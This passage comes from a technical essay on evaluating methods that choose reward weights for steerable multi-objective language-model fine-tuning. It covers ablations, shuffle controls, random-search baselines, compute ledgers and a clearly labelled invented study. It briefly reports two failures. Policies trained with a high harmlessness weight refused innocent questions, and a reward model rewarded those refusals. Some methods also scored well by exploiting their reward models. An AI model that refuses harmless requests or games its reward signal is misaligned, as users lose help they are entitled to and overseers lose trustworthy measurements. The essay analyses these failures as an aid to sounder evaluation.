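We cannot tell from the ablation how much of the 12% and 27% leads came from the adversary. The ablation used a different dataset, HH-RLHF, and Lee and colleagues plot its fronts without reporting hypervolumes. All three fixed distributions were also symmetric, whereas the adversary can favour one objective. An asymmetric fixed distribution, such as one with concentrations of 2 and 6, might have done as well.

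A distribution tuned for each task would be a stronger baseline. Trying all three concentrations and keeping the best would take about 27 GPU hours, roughly three times as many as MAESTRO uses. MAESTRO's lead would then be modest on harmlessness and helpfulness but still substantial on humour and helpfulness, though a search that included asymmetric distributions might close that gap. If it did, MAESTRO's advantage would be that it avoids the search, which is still useful. MAESTRO also has its own setting, η, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three.

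Two of the controls for adaptive reward weights would also work here. A developer could fix α at its average over a MAESTRO run, or replace the adversary with a preset schedule. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) uses such a schedule, starting with equal weights and widening the range of preferences during training, without measuring which ones the policy performs badly on. If a schedule like this works as well as the adversary, the adversary is unnecessary.

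### New reward models and harmless questions

A steerable policy can score well by exploiting its reward models. To check for this, Lee and colleagues re-scored every method's existing responses for harmlessness and helpfulness, using reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both datasets. RiC collapsed, although it had responded well to its weights under the original scorers. RiC learns to reproduce target values from particular reward models, so it probably depends on them more than the other methods.

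The check also exposed a fault in the original harmlessness model. On HH-RLHF, policies with a high harmlessness weight refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original model gave these refusals high scores, while the new one penalized them. As a result, the half of every HH-RLHF front that favours harmlessness got worse on both objectives under the new scorers. BeaverTails didn't have this problem, because refusing is usually the right response to its requests.

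This weakens the part of the ablation that relied on HH-RLHF. A distribution could score well on harmlessness and helpfulness because the policy trained with it refuses more often. Re-scoring the three fixed distributions with the new reward models would show whether the modest gap is real, and would require no training. The humour comparison doesn't use the faulty model, so its larger gap is better evidence for the adversary.

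### Does the policy follow its weights?

A policy can have an excellent front without responding to its preference input. Shuffling the preference inputs is a simple control for this. The evaluator pairs the reward vectors already measured at each setting with weights from other settings, then recomputes the inner product (the average weighted sum under the stated weights). The table applies this control to the three example models from the discussion of metrics, plus a stronger model that never changes its behaviour.

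| Model | Inner product | After shuffling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Ignores the weights | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Reverses the weights | 0.39 | 0.56 | −0.17 |
| Ignores the weights, always scores (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The difference equals the sum over objectives of the covariance between an objective's weight and its reward. It is positive only if rewards tend to be higher when the request gives their objectives more weight, so raising rewards equally across all requests does not increase it. The evaluator can compute it without collecting new responses.

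Shuffling the weights during training is a stricter test. The prompt states one weight vector while the program scores the response with another, so the stated weights carry no information about the reward. If the resulting policy has the same hypervolume as one trained with matching weights, steering did not produce that hypervolume.

Karouzos and Aletras ran a similar test on their method, LambdaMix. It trains one LoRA adapter per objective and uses the weight vector twice, to mix the adapters that generate a response and to weight the rewards that update them. During training, they fixed the weights to be equal for one use, the other, or both. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B on helpfulness and harmlessness. They evaluated all models at the same eleven mixtures. The *span* is the difference between the highest and lowest average reward across those mixtures.

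| What varied during training | Hypervolume | Span of helpfulness | Span of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter mixture and reward weights together | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Adapter mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The last model was given no preference other than equal weights, and its rewards barely changed. Yet its hypervolume was higher than that of the best competing method, a prompt-conditioned policy at 0.776. Hypervolume is therefore poor evidence of steering. Karouzos and Aletras leave open whether the two uses of the weights have to match. Shuffling during training would test this.

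Another necessary control is the starting model, given the same prompts, because a chat model may already follow an instruction to be 80% harmless. Lee and colleagues made this comparison while testing whether steering transfers. They took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed only the objectives named in its prompt, and evaluated it on humour and helpfulness, then did the reverse. The transferred policies covered four to five times the range of the starting model, so some of what they learned about following weights carried over to a new pair of objectives. But the starting model was LLaMA-2-7B, from 2023, and newer models follow instructions better, so this control should become harder to beat.

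Training doesn't always make a policy very steerable. On Qwen3.5-9B, the prompt-conditioned policy that Karouzos and Aletras trained had spans of only 0.30 and 0.38, less than a fifth of LambdaMix's. It was still the most responsive of the four steerable methods, including Panacea, that they compared with their own. They suggest that a policy has to learn what a written priority means, whereas LambdaMix changes the parameters directly. The base model, prompts and training algorithm differ from MAESTRO's, and neither group tested the other's method.

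Finally, the evaluator can check *rank agreement*, which is whether raising an objective's weight raises its reward. For an ideal policy with two objectives, an objective's reward never falls as its weight rises. With more objectives, this holds if the other weights stay in the same proportions. Karouzos and Aletras count *reversals*, the steps between neighbouring settings where the reward falls although the weight rises. Over ten steps, LambdaMix had one reversal on helpfulness and none on harmlessness, while the prompt-conditioned policy had three on helpfulness and two on harmlessness. If the weights had no effect and rewards differed between settings only by random noise, a model would average five reversals per objective and would have three or fewer about 6% of the time.

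Counting reversals can miss a serious failure. If the reward rises over the first six settings, then drops and rises again over the remaining five while staying below all six earlier values, there is only one reversal. Yet 30 of the 55 pairs of settings are in the wrong order. Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, is −0.09 here. It is a better summary than the number of reversals, but it ignores the size of the changes, so the evaluator should report the span too.

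### Steering without training

Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, adapt the weights while the model writes. Their method needs no training and no reward models. For each objective, it runs the model with a prompt that describes only that objective, and measures how much more likely this prompt makes the words written so far. The accumulated log-ratio R_k serves as a stand-in for the reward. Before each token, MATO changes the user's weights w_k to

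w_k* = w_k exp(−R_k/τ) / (w₁ exp(−R₁/τ) + … + w_d exp(−R_d/τ))

It combines the separate predictions using the new weights, much as multi-objective decoding does. It then multiplies the result by the prediction from a prompt that states all the objectives and the user's original weights, and amplifies the combined preference signal.

The rule shifts weight towards objectives with lower accumulated values, which can work against the user's request. Suppose a user wants 80% helpfulness and 20% humour, and the accumulated values so far are 1.2 and 0.2. With τ = 1, the setting in the experiments, the weights become 0.60 and 0.40. Yet the text may score higher on helpfulness because the user asked for more of it. A larger τ keeps the weights closer to the request but reduces the rebalancing.

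Luo and colleagues tested steering on helpfulness and humour at six weightings with Qwen3-8B. Separately trained models, RiC and multi-objective decoding produced smooth, well-spread fronts but generally lower rewards. The untrained model with the weights in its prompt earned high rewards, but its points were badly spread. MATO had a much better front than the other training-free methods. These results support using the untrained model as a control and measuring its steering separately from its rewards.

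An ablation on Qwen3-0.6B kept the user's weights fixed instead of adapting them. The average preference score fell from 2.99 to 2.88 on a five-point scale, and the average score on each response's lowest-scoring preference fell from 1.87 to 1.80. The gains from adapting the weights are therefore small. The test gave all preferences equal weight, so it doesn't show whether adapting helps or harms users who weight their preferences unequally.

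MATO and MAESTRO both focus on the objectives that are going badly, but MAESTRO does so only during training and doesn't change the user's weights afterwards. Luo and colleagues did not compare the two. MATO takes 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for a single trained model. On comparable hardware, the extra time would exceed MAESTRO's nine GPU hours of training after about 290,000 tokens, or roughly a thousand responses of 300 tokens. Training therefore takes less GPU time overall for a busy assistant with stable objectives. MATO makes more sense when users keep naming new objectives that have no reward model.

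## Designing a comparison that can show a real gain

A new rule for choosing weights can beat random weights because it had more training runs, better training settings or a favourable metric. Researchers can rule out most of these explanations by deciding in advance what to claim, which baselines could refute it and how much compute each method may use. Researchers in hyperparameter tuning and neural architecture search faced the same problem earlier and adopted random search as a standard comparison.

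### Random search in two older fields

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer fixes before training. Developers used to choose them by hand or try every combination on a grid. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, tuned seven hyperparameters of a small neural network on eight image datasets. The best of 8 random trials matched or beat grid searches that averaged 100 trials. On any one dataset, only one to four of the hyperparameters mattered much, and a grid wastes trials varying the rest. If only one of two settings matters, a three-by-three grid tests three values of it, while nine random trials test nine.

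This advantage only partly carries over to reward weights. With two objectives there is only one free weight, so a grid wastes no trials. Random search also had limits in the original setting. On a harder model with up to 32 hyperparameters, an expert's manual search used 41 trials on average. Random search with 128 trials did better on one dataset, equally well on four and worse on three. Bergstra and Bengio proposed random search as the baseline for future adaptive methods and did not claim it was the best method.

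Neural architecture search automates the design of a neural network's structure. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) found that leading papers had compared their methods with very weak random baselines, which tried 1, 8 or 24 networks. Li and Talwalkar's own random search tried over 300 networks on a language task and over 700 on an image task, using early stopping to abandon unpromising networks partway through training.

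| Method | Language task (perplexity, lower is better) | Image task (error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random baseline (8 and 24 networks) | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| DARTS, a leading search method | 55.7 | 2.76% |

The better baseline removed about 80% of DARTS's lead on the language task and half of it on the image task. On the language task, the earlier baseline had enough computing time but tried few networks because it trained each one in full, which took half a GPU day per network. Early stopping cut the average to nine minutes. A random baseline therefore needs both the same number of GPU hours and the same shortcuts as the tested method.

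Principled search can still beat random search by a wide margin. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) reports on a competition in which 65 teams submitted tuning algorithms. Each algorithm had 128 evaluations on each of 60 hidden problems, and 61 teams beat random search. Random search would have needed 121 times as many evaluations, about 15,500, to match the winner. But these algorithms could learn from 16 rounds of eight results each. A developer who fine-tunes a dozen language models has much less to learn from, so this success doesn't show that a rule for choosing reward weights will work.

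These studies changed what researchers expect from an evaluation. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, included random baselines in a checklist for authors and reviewers. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, highly recommends random search as a comparison for new methods. Researchers also built *tabular benchmarks*, which store the results of every network in a small search space, so anyone can test a search method by looking up results instead of training networks.

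A tabular benchmark would suit reward weights well. For three objectives, training with three seeds at each point of the 66-point grid would take 198 runs. Once someone had published the reward vectors, other researchers could compare selection rules with thousands of random portfolios using little further compute. They would need several such tables, because a rule tuned on one set of rewards may fail on another.

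### State the claim first

"Better than random weights" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own control and measure.

| Claim | Control | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Better coverage with the same number of deployed models | Random policies pruned to that number after equal training | Average utility or worst gap on new weight vectors |
| The same coverage with less training | Random portfolios with increasing numbers of runs | Runs needed to reach a given score |
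| A better single model | Fixed weights tuned with the same budget | Weighted sum at weights chosen in advance |
| Better steering | The same steerable policy trained on a fixed distribution of weights | Inner product, and how far it falls when the evaluator shuffles the weights |

The measure has to match the claim, as the examples with lopsided and balanced policies showed. For a single model, the researcher also has to fix the evaluation weights before seeing the results, because picking them afterwards can make any policy on the Pareto front that maximizes some weighted sum look best.

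A study can test several claims, but it should name one as the main claim. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has a 19% chance of passing at least one.

### Climb a ladder of baselines

Comparing a method against a series of increasingly strong baselines shows where its gain comes from. In the table, K is the number of policies in the final portfolio and N is the total number the tested method trained.

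| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| One model trained with equal weights | Users benefit from a choice of models, or the objectives need unequal weights |
| Corners plus evenly spaced weights | The rule places weights better than a fixed design does |
| K random runs | The rule's portfolio is better than a typical random one of the same size |
| N runs, at the corners and at random weights, pruned to K | The rule finds better candidates even when the baseline can also discard poor ones |
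| Fixed weights tuned by ordinary search | The rule beats trial and error or, if it adapts weights during training, the adaptation helps |

Lindauer and Hutter make a similar distinction between random sampling, which draws one network and keeps it, and random search, which tries many and keeps the best. They recommend comparing with both. If random sampling does well, the options are good and searching can improve little on them. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) found this in architecture search, where the average network in a popular search space performed extremely well and the training procedure mattered more than the choice of network.

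The same can happen with reward weights. If K random runs do almost as well as every other method, the rewards may hardly conflict, or a few policies may be good enough for everyone. A tie on such a task is weak evidence about the rule. The study needs at least one task where placing the weights well could matter. Researchers can check for this by looking for a large difference between the best and the average random portfolio.

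The last baseline is *local search*, which *Neural Architecture Search* describes as a strong and simple method. It evaluates all the close neighbours of the best option so far, moves to the best of them and repeats. A neighbour of a weight vector could be the same vector with 0.1 of the weight moved from one objective to another. With three objectives, each vector has up to six neighbours, so a portfolio of four has up to 24. Trying them all would exceed most fine-tuning budgets, but a developer could start from a pruned random portfolio and try a few.

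These baselines will not always rank in the order the table lists them. Corners beat random draws easily on some of PALM's tasks and lost to them on another. Reporting all five prevents a researcher from choosing the weakest one after seeing the results.

### Keep a budget ledger

The comparison should count every training run a developer would need to use the method on a new task, including failed runs, runs whose policies were discarded and runs used to choose the method's own settings. PALM's published comparison, by contrast, gave the random baseline only as many runs as there were policies in the final portfolio.

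For architecture search, Lindauer and Hutter give a formula for the total time when a researcher runs k searches and keeps the best result:

total time = k × (T_search + T_valid) + T_final

T_search is the time for one search, T_valid is the time to validate its result, and T_final is the time to train the chosen network. Five searches of 20 GPU hours, each with 2 hours of validation, followed by 30 hours of final training, take 140 GPU hours. Reporting only the winning search and the final training would give 50. For a portfolio, T_final is usually zero because the search has already trained the policies.

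Lindauer and Hutter also count the time spent tuning the search method. If a method is said to need tuning for each new dataset, they treat that as a warning sign, because the developer has only replaced one manual search with another. A rule for choosing weights may have its own grid spacing, tolerance or learning rate, and tuning these can take more runs than tuning the reward weights directly.

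The comparison should list other resources separately. Choosing among policies requires responses and reward scores. Storage depends on the number of deployed models. Decoding compute grows with use, so it matters most for mixtures of several models that serve many users.

Work that researchers do only to score a method should not count toward the method's budget. To calculate approximation gaps on HelpSteer, Kim and colleagues needed a separately trained policy for each of 50 test weight vectors, about four times as many policies as PALM trained in a search. A developer who only wants a portfolio doesn't need those policies.

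Reporting performance at several budgets is more informative than reporting it at one. Without extra training, a researcher can stop each method after 4, 8, 12 and 16 runs, choose the best K policies so far and score them. Li and Talwalkar suggest summarizing the resulting curve by its *multiple of random search*, which is how many times as much computing time random search would need to do equally well.

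Early stopping can strengthen the random baseline here too. The computing time for 20 full runs is enough to train 44 policies for a quarter of the usual steps and then finish training 12 of them. But early rankings can mislead. In one of Li and Talwalkar's experiments with DARTS, the network that was best of four after 100 epochs was the worst after 600. A researcher should use a few complete runs to check that early scores predict final ones.

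### Separate choosing from scoring

Reusing weight vectors, prompts or reward models can leak information from selection into the final score. Kim and colleagues avoided this for weight vectors by choosing PALM's portfolios with 1,000 uniform draws plus extra points on the corners and edges of the simplex, then scoring them on other draws. But on HelpSteer, selection and scoring both used reward vectors computed from the same 100 prompts, with four responses to each. If a policy did well on its 400 responses by chance, that luck raised its final score too. Both steps also used the reward model from training.

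A cleaner design uses separate prompts for training, choosing and scoring, and at least one reward model that no method has trained on. The scoring set should stay unused until the portfolio and its settings are final. Kurin and colleagues point out that several multi-task papers reported results on validation data, which makes overfitting easier.

Even with separate data, the researcher may be unsure which policy is best. Suppose two policies have validation scores of 70.2 and 70.0, each with a standard error of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the first has only about a 61% chance of being better. If their test scores are 69 and 71, researchers would usually report 69, but slightly different validation responses could have led them to report 71. Bergstra and Bengio instead weight each test score by the probability that its policy is best, which gives an average of 69.8 here. The same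 calculation works for whole portfolios.

Human judges should check a sample of responses, because all the reward models may share a flaw, such as rewarding needless refusals. The judges should see responses from the tested method and the strongest baseline in random order, without knowing which method produced each. They can rate each objective separately, since few people can reliably judge whether a response is 70% helpful and 30% brief. If the study also asks for an overall preference, about 780 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large failure but not to confirm a small gain.

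### Place the method among random results

An average over random portfolios hides how often a lucky draw does as well as the tested method. It is better to report where the method falls in the distribution of random results. With m independent random portfolios, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random portfolios that score at least as well) / (m + 1)

If the method's portfolio were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability 1/(m + 1), which is the smallest p-value the comparison can give.

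| Random portfolios | Smallest possible p-value | Runs needed for portfolios of four |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 20 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 76 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 396 |

With only three or five random portfolios per task, as in PALM's comparison, this test could not give a p-value below 0.17 on any single task, however large the lead. Adding tasks lowers that minimum more than adding draws does. A method that beat all five random portfolios on each of two independent tasks would have a p-value of 1/36, or 0.03, with ten random portfolios in total. A small p-value shows only that the portfolio is unlike a random one, and training at the corners could be enough to get that result on some tasks.

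There is a cheaper way to estimate the distribution. A researcher can train 20 policies at random weight vectors, record their reward vectors once and score every possible set of four. There are

20 × 19 × 18 × 17 / 24 = 4,845

such sets, which would take 19,380 training runs if each were trained separately. The share of sets that beat the tested method estimates how often a developer with four random runs would do better.

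The 4,845 sets are not independent, so beating all of them does not give a p-value of 1/4,846. Two sets chosen at random share at least one policy 62% of the time, and at most five sets of four can have no policies in common. Each policy appears in 969 of the sets, so one lucky policy could change the estimated share by up to 20 percentage points. A researcher can gauge the uncertainty by leaving out each policy in turn and seeing how much the share changes. Bergstra and Bengio avoided the overlap by dividing 256 random trials into 32 separate experiments of eight, which is easy when each trial takes little compute.

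Kim and colleagues may already have enough policies for a much better random baseline. On their mathematics task, they trained a policy at each of 20 uniformly drawn test weights, which gives 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three to compare with PALM's portfolio. Each pair or set of three would have an unfair advantage at the weights its policies were trained on, so scoring should exclude those weights for both it and PALM's portfolio.

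For claims about a single model, the same pool gives the whole random-search curve. If the 20 policies are ranked from best to worst, the chance that the policy in place i is the best of s random picks is

C(20 − i, s − 1) / C(20, s)

where C is the binomial coefficient. With four picks, the top policy has a 20% chance of being the best and the second has a 17% chance. Weighting the scores by these chances gives the average result of keeping the best of four runs.

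Repeated results vary for three reasons, and a study should measure each:

- *Weight-draw noise* comes from the random choice of weights. The researcher measures it by drawing new portfolios.
- *Training-seed noise* remains when the weights stay the same. Training the same portfolio again with new seeds reveals it.
- *Evaluation noise* comes from the limited number of prompts and responses. Rescoring the same policies on new ones reveals it.

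Suppose rescoring the same model gives a standard deviation of 0.3 points, retraining and rescoring gives 0.5, and drawing new weights as well gives 1.3. If the sources are independent, their variances add, so training seeds account for √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4 points and weight draws for √(1.3² − 0.5²) = 1.2. Because most of the variation comes from the weight draws, adding prompts would hardly help, and the study should use more random portfolios instead.

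The tested method needs repeated runs too. In its first run, one of Li and Talwalkar's own random-search methods appeared to set a record on the language task, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.7 for DARTS. When they repeated the search with new seeds, it reached only 56.5.

### Decide how large a gain is worth having

With enough repeats, even a trivial gain becomes statistically significant, so the researcher should decide before training what the smallest worthwhile gain is. One way is to compare it with the gain from extra random runs. If doubling the number of random runs raises average utility by one point, developers for whom training is cheap would probably not bother with a rule that raises it by half a point.

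The study should then compare the confidence interval for the gain with this threshold. If the whole interval lies above the threshold, the gain is worthwhile. If the whole interval lies below it, the study has ruled out a worthwhile gain, though there may be a smaller one. If the interval includes the threshold, the study needs more runs. A large p-value alone is not enough to tell whether the rule is useless or the study was too small.

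### An invented study

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team has a new rule for choosing reward weights and wants to deploy four policies that trade off helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity. Its main claim is that the rule gives better coverage with four deployed policies. The team measures average utility over 200 new weight vectors, on a scale from 0 to 100, and sets the smallest worthwhile gain at 1.0 point.

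The rule calls for training 12 policies and keeping four. Over five repeats with new training seeds, its portfolios average 70.3. The team also trains 20 policies at random weights and scores all 4,845 possible sets of four. These sets average 66.1, and only 73 of them (1.5%) reach 70.3. The rule seems to gain 4.2 points, four times the threshold.

The ledger shows a problem.

| Entry | New rule | Four random runs |
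|---|---|---|
| Runs to tune the method's settings | 8 | 0 |
| Runs in the search | 12 | 4 |
| Training time, at 3 GPU hours per run | 60 hours | 12 hours |
| Policies discarded | 16 | 0 |
| Responses generated to choose policies | 40,000 | 0 |
| Models stored | 4 | 4 |
| Models run for each token | 1 | 1 |

The rule had five times as much training as the random baseline, and its failed runs could be discarded. The team therefore gives the random baseline 20 runs as well, three at the corners and 17 at random weights. It prunes them to four using the same validation prompts it used for the rule, and repeats the whole procedure five times.

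| Method | Training runs | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| One model with equal weights | 1 | 61.4 |
| Four random runs | 4 | 66.1 |
| Three corners and equal weights | 4 | 68.0 |
| Local search from a random portfolio | 20 | 70.0 |
| Corners and random weights, pruned to four | 20 | 70.1 |
| New rule | 20 | 70.3 |

The gain has shrunk from 4.2 points to 0.2. Across five results each, the standard deviation is 0.42 for the rule and 0.57 for the matched random baseline, so the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. The whole interval is below the threshold of 1.0, so the team can reject its main claim. Human judges also show no clear preference, choosing the rule's responses in 50.5% of 800 blind comparisons, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

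The earlier result was misleading because a developer with 20 random policies can prune them to a good set of four instead of accepting a typical one. Pruning searches all 4,845 possible sets, so reaching the top 1.5% is unremarkable.

The rule may still reduce training on later tasks. Eight of its 20 runs were used to tune its settings, so a developer who could reuse those settings would need only 12. On the original task, the random baseline scores 69.4 with 12 runs and needs 24 to reach 70.3. Reduced training on later tasks is a different claim, which the team noticed only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

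The team freezes the settings and tries the rule on two new sets of rewards, again with five repeats. With 12 runs, the rule matches random portfolios of 22 runs on one task and 19 on the other. This saves 30 and 21 GPU hours, and the saving on the first task alone exceeds the 24 hours spent on tuning. If the savings are similar on further tasks, the team can claim that its rule reaches the same coverage with less training, but not that it produces better portfolios.
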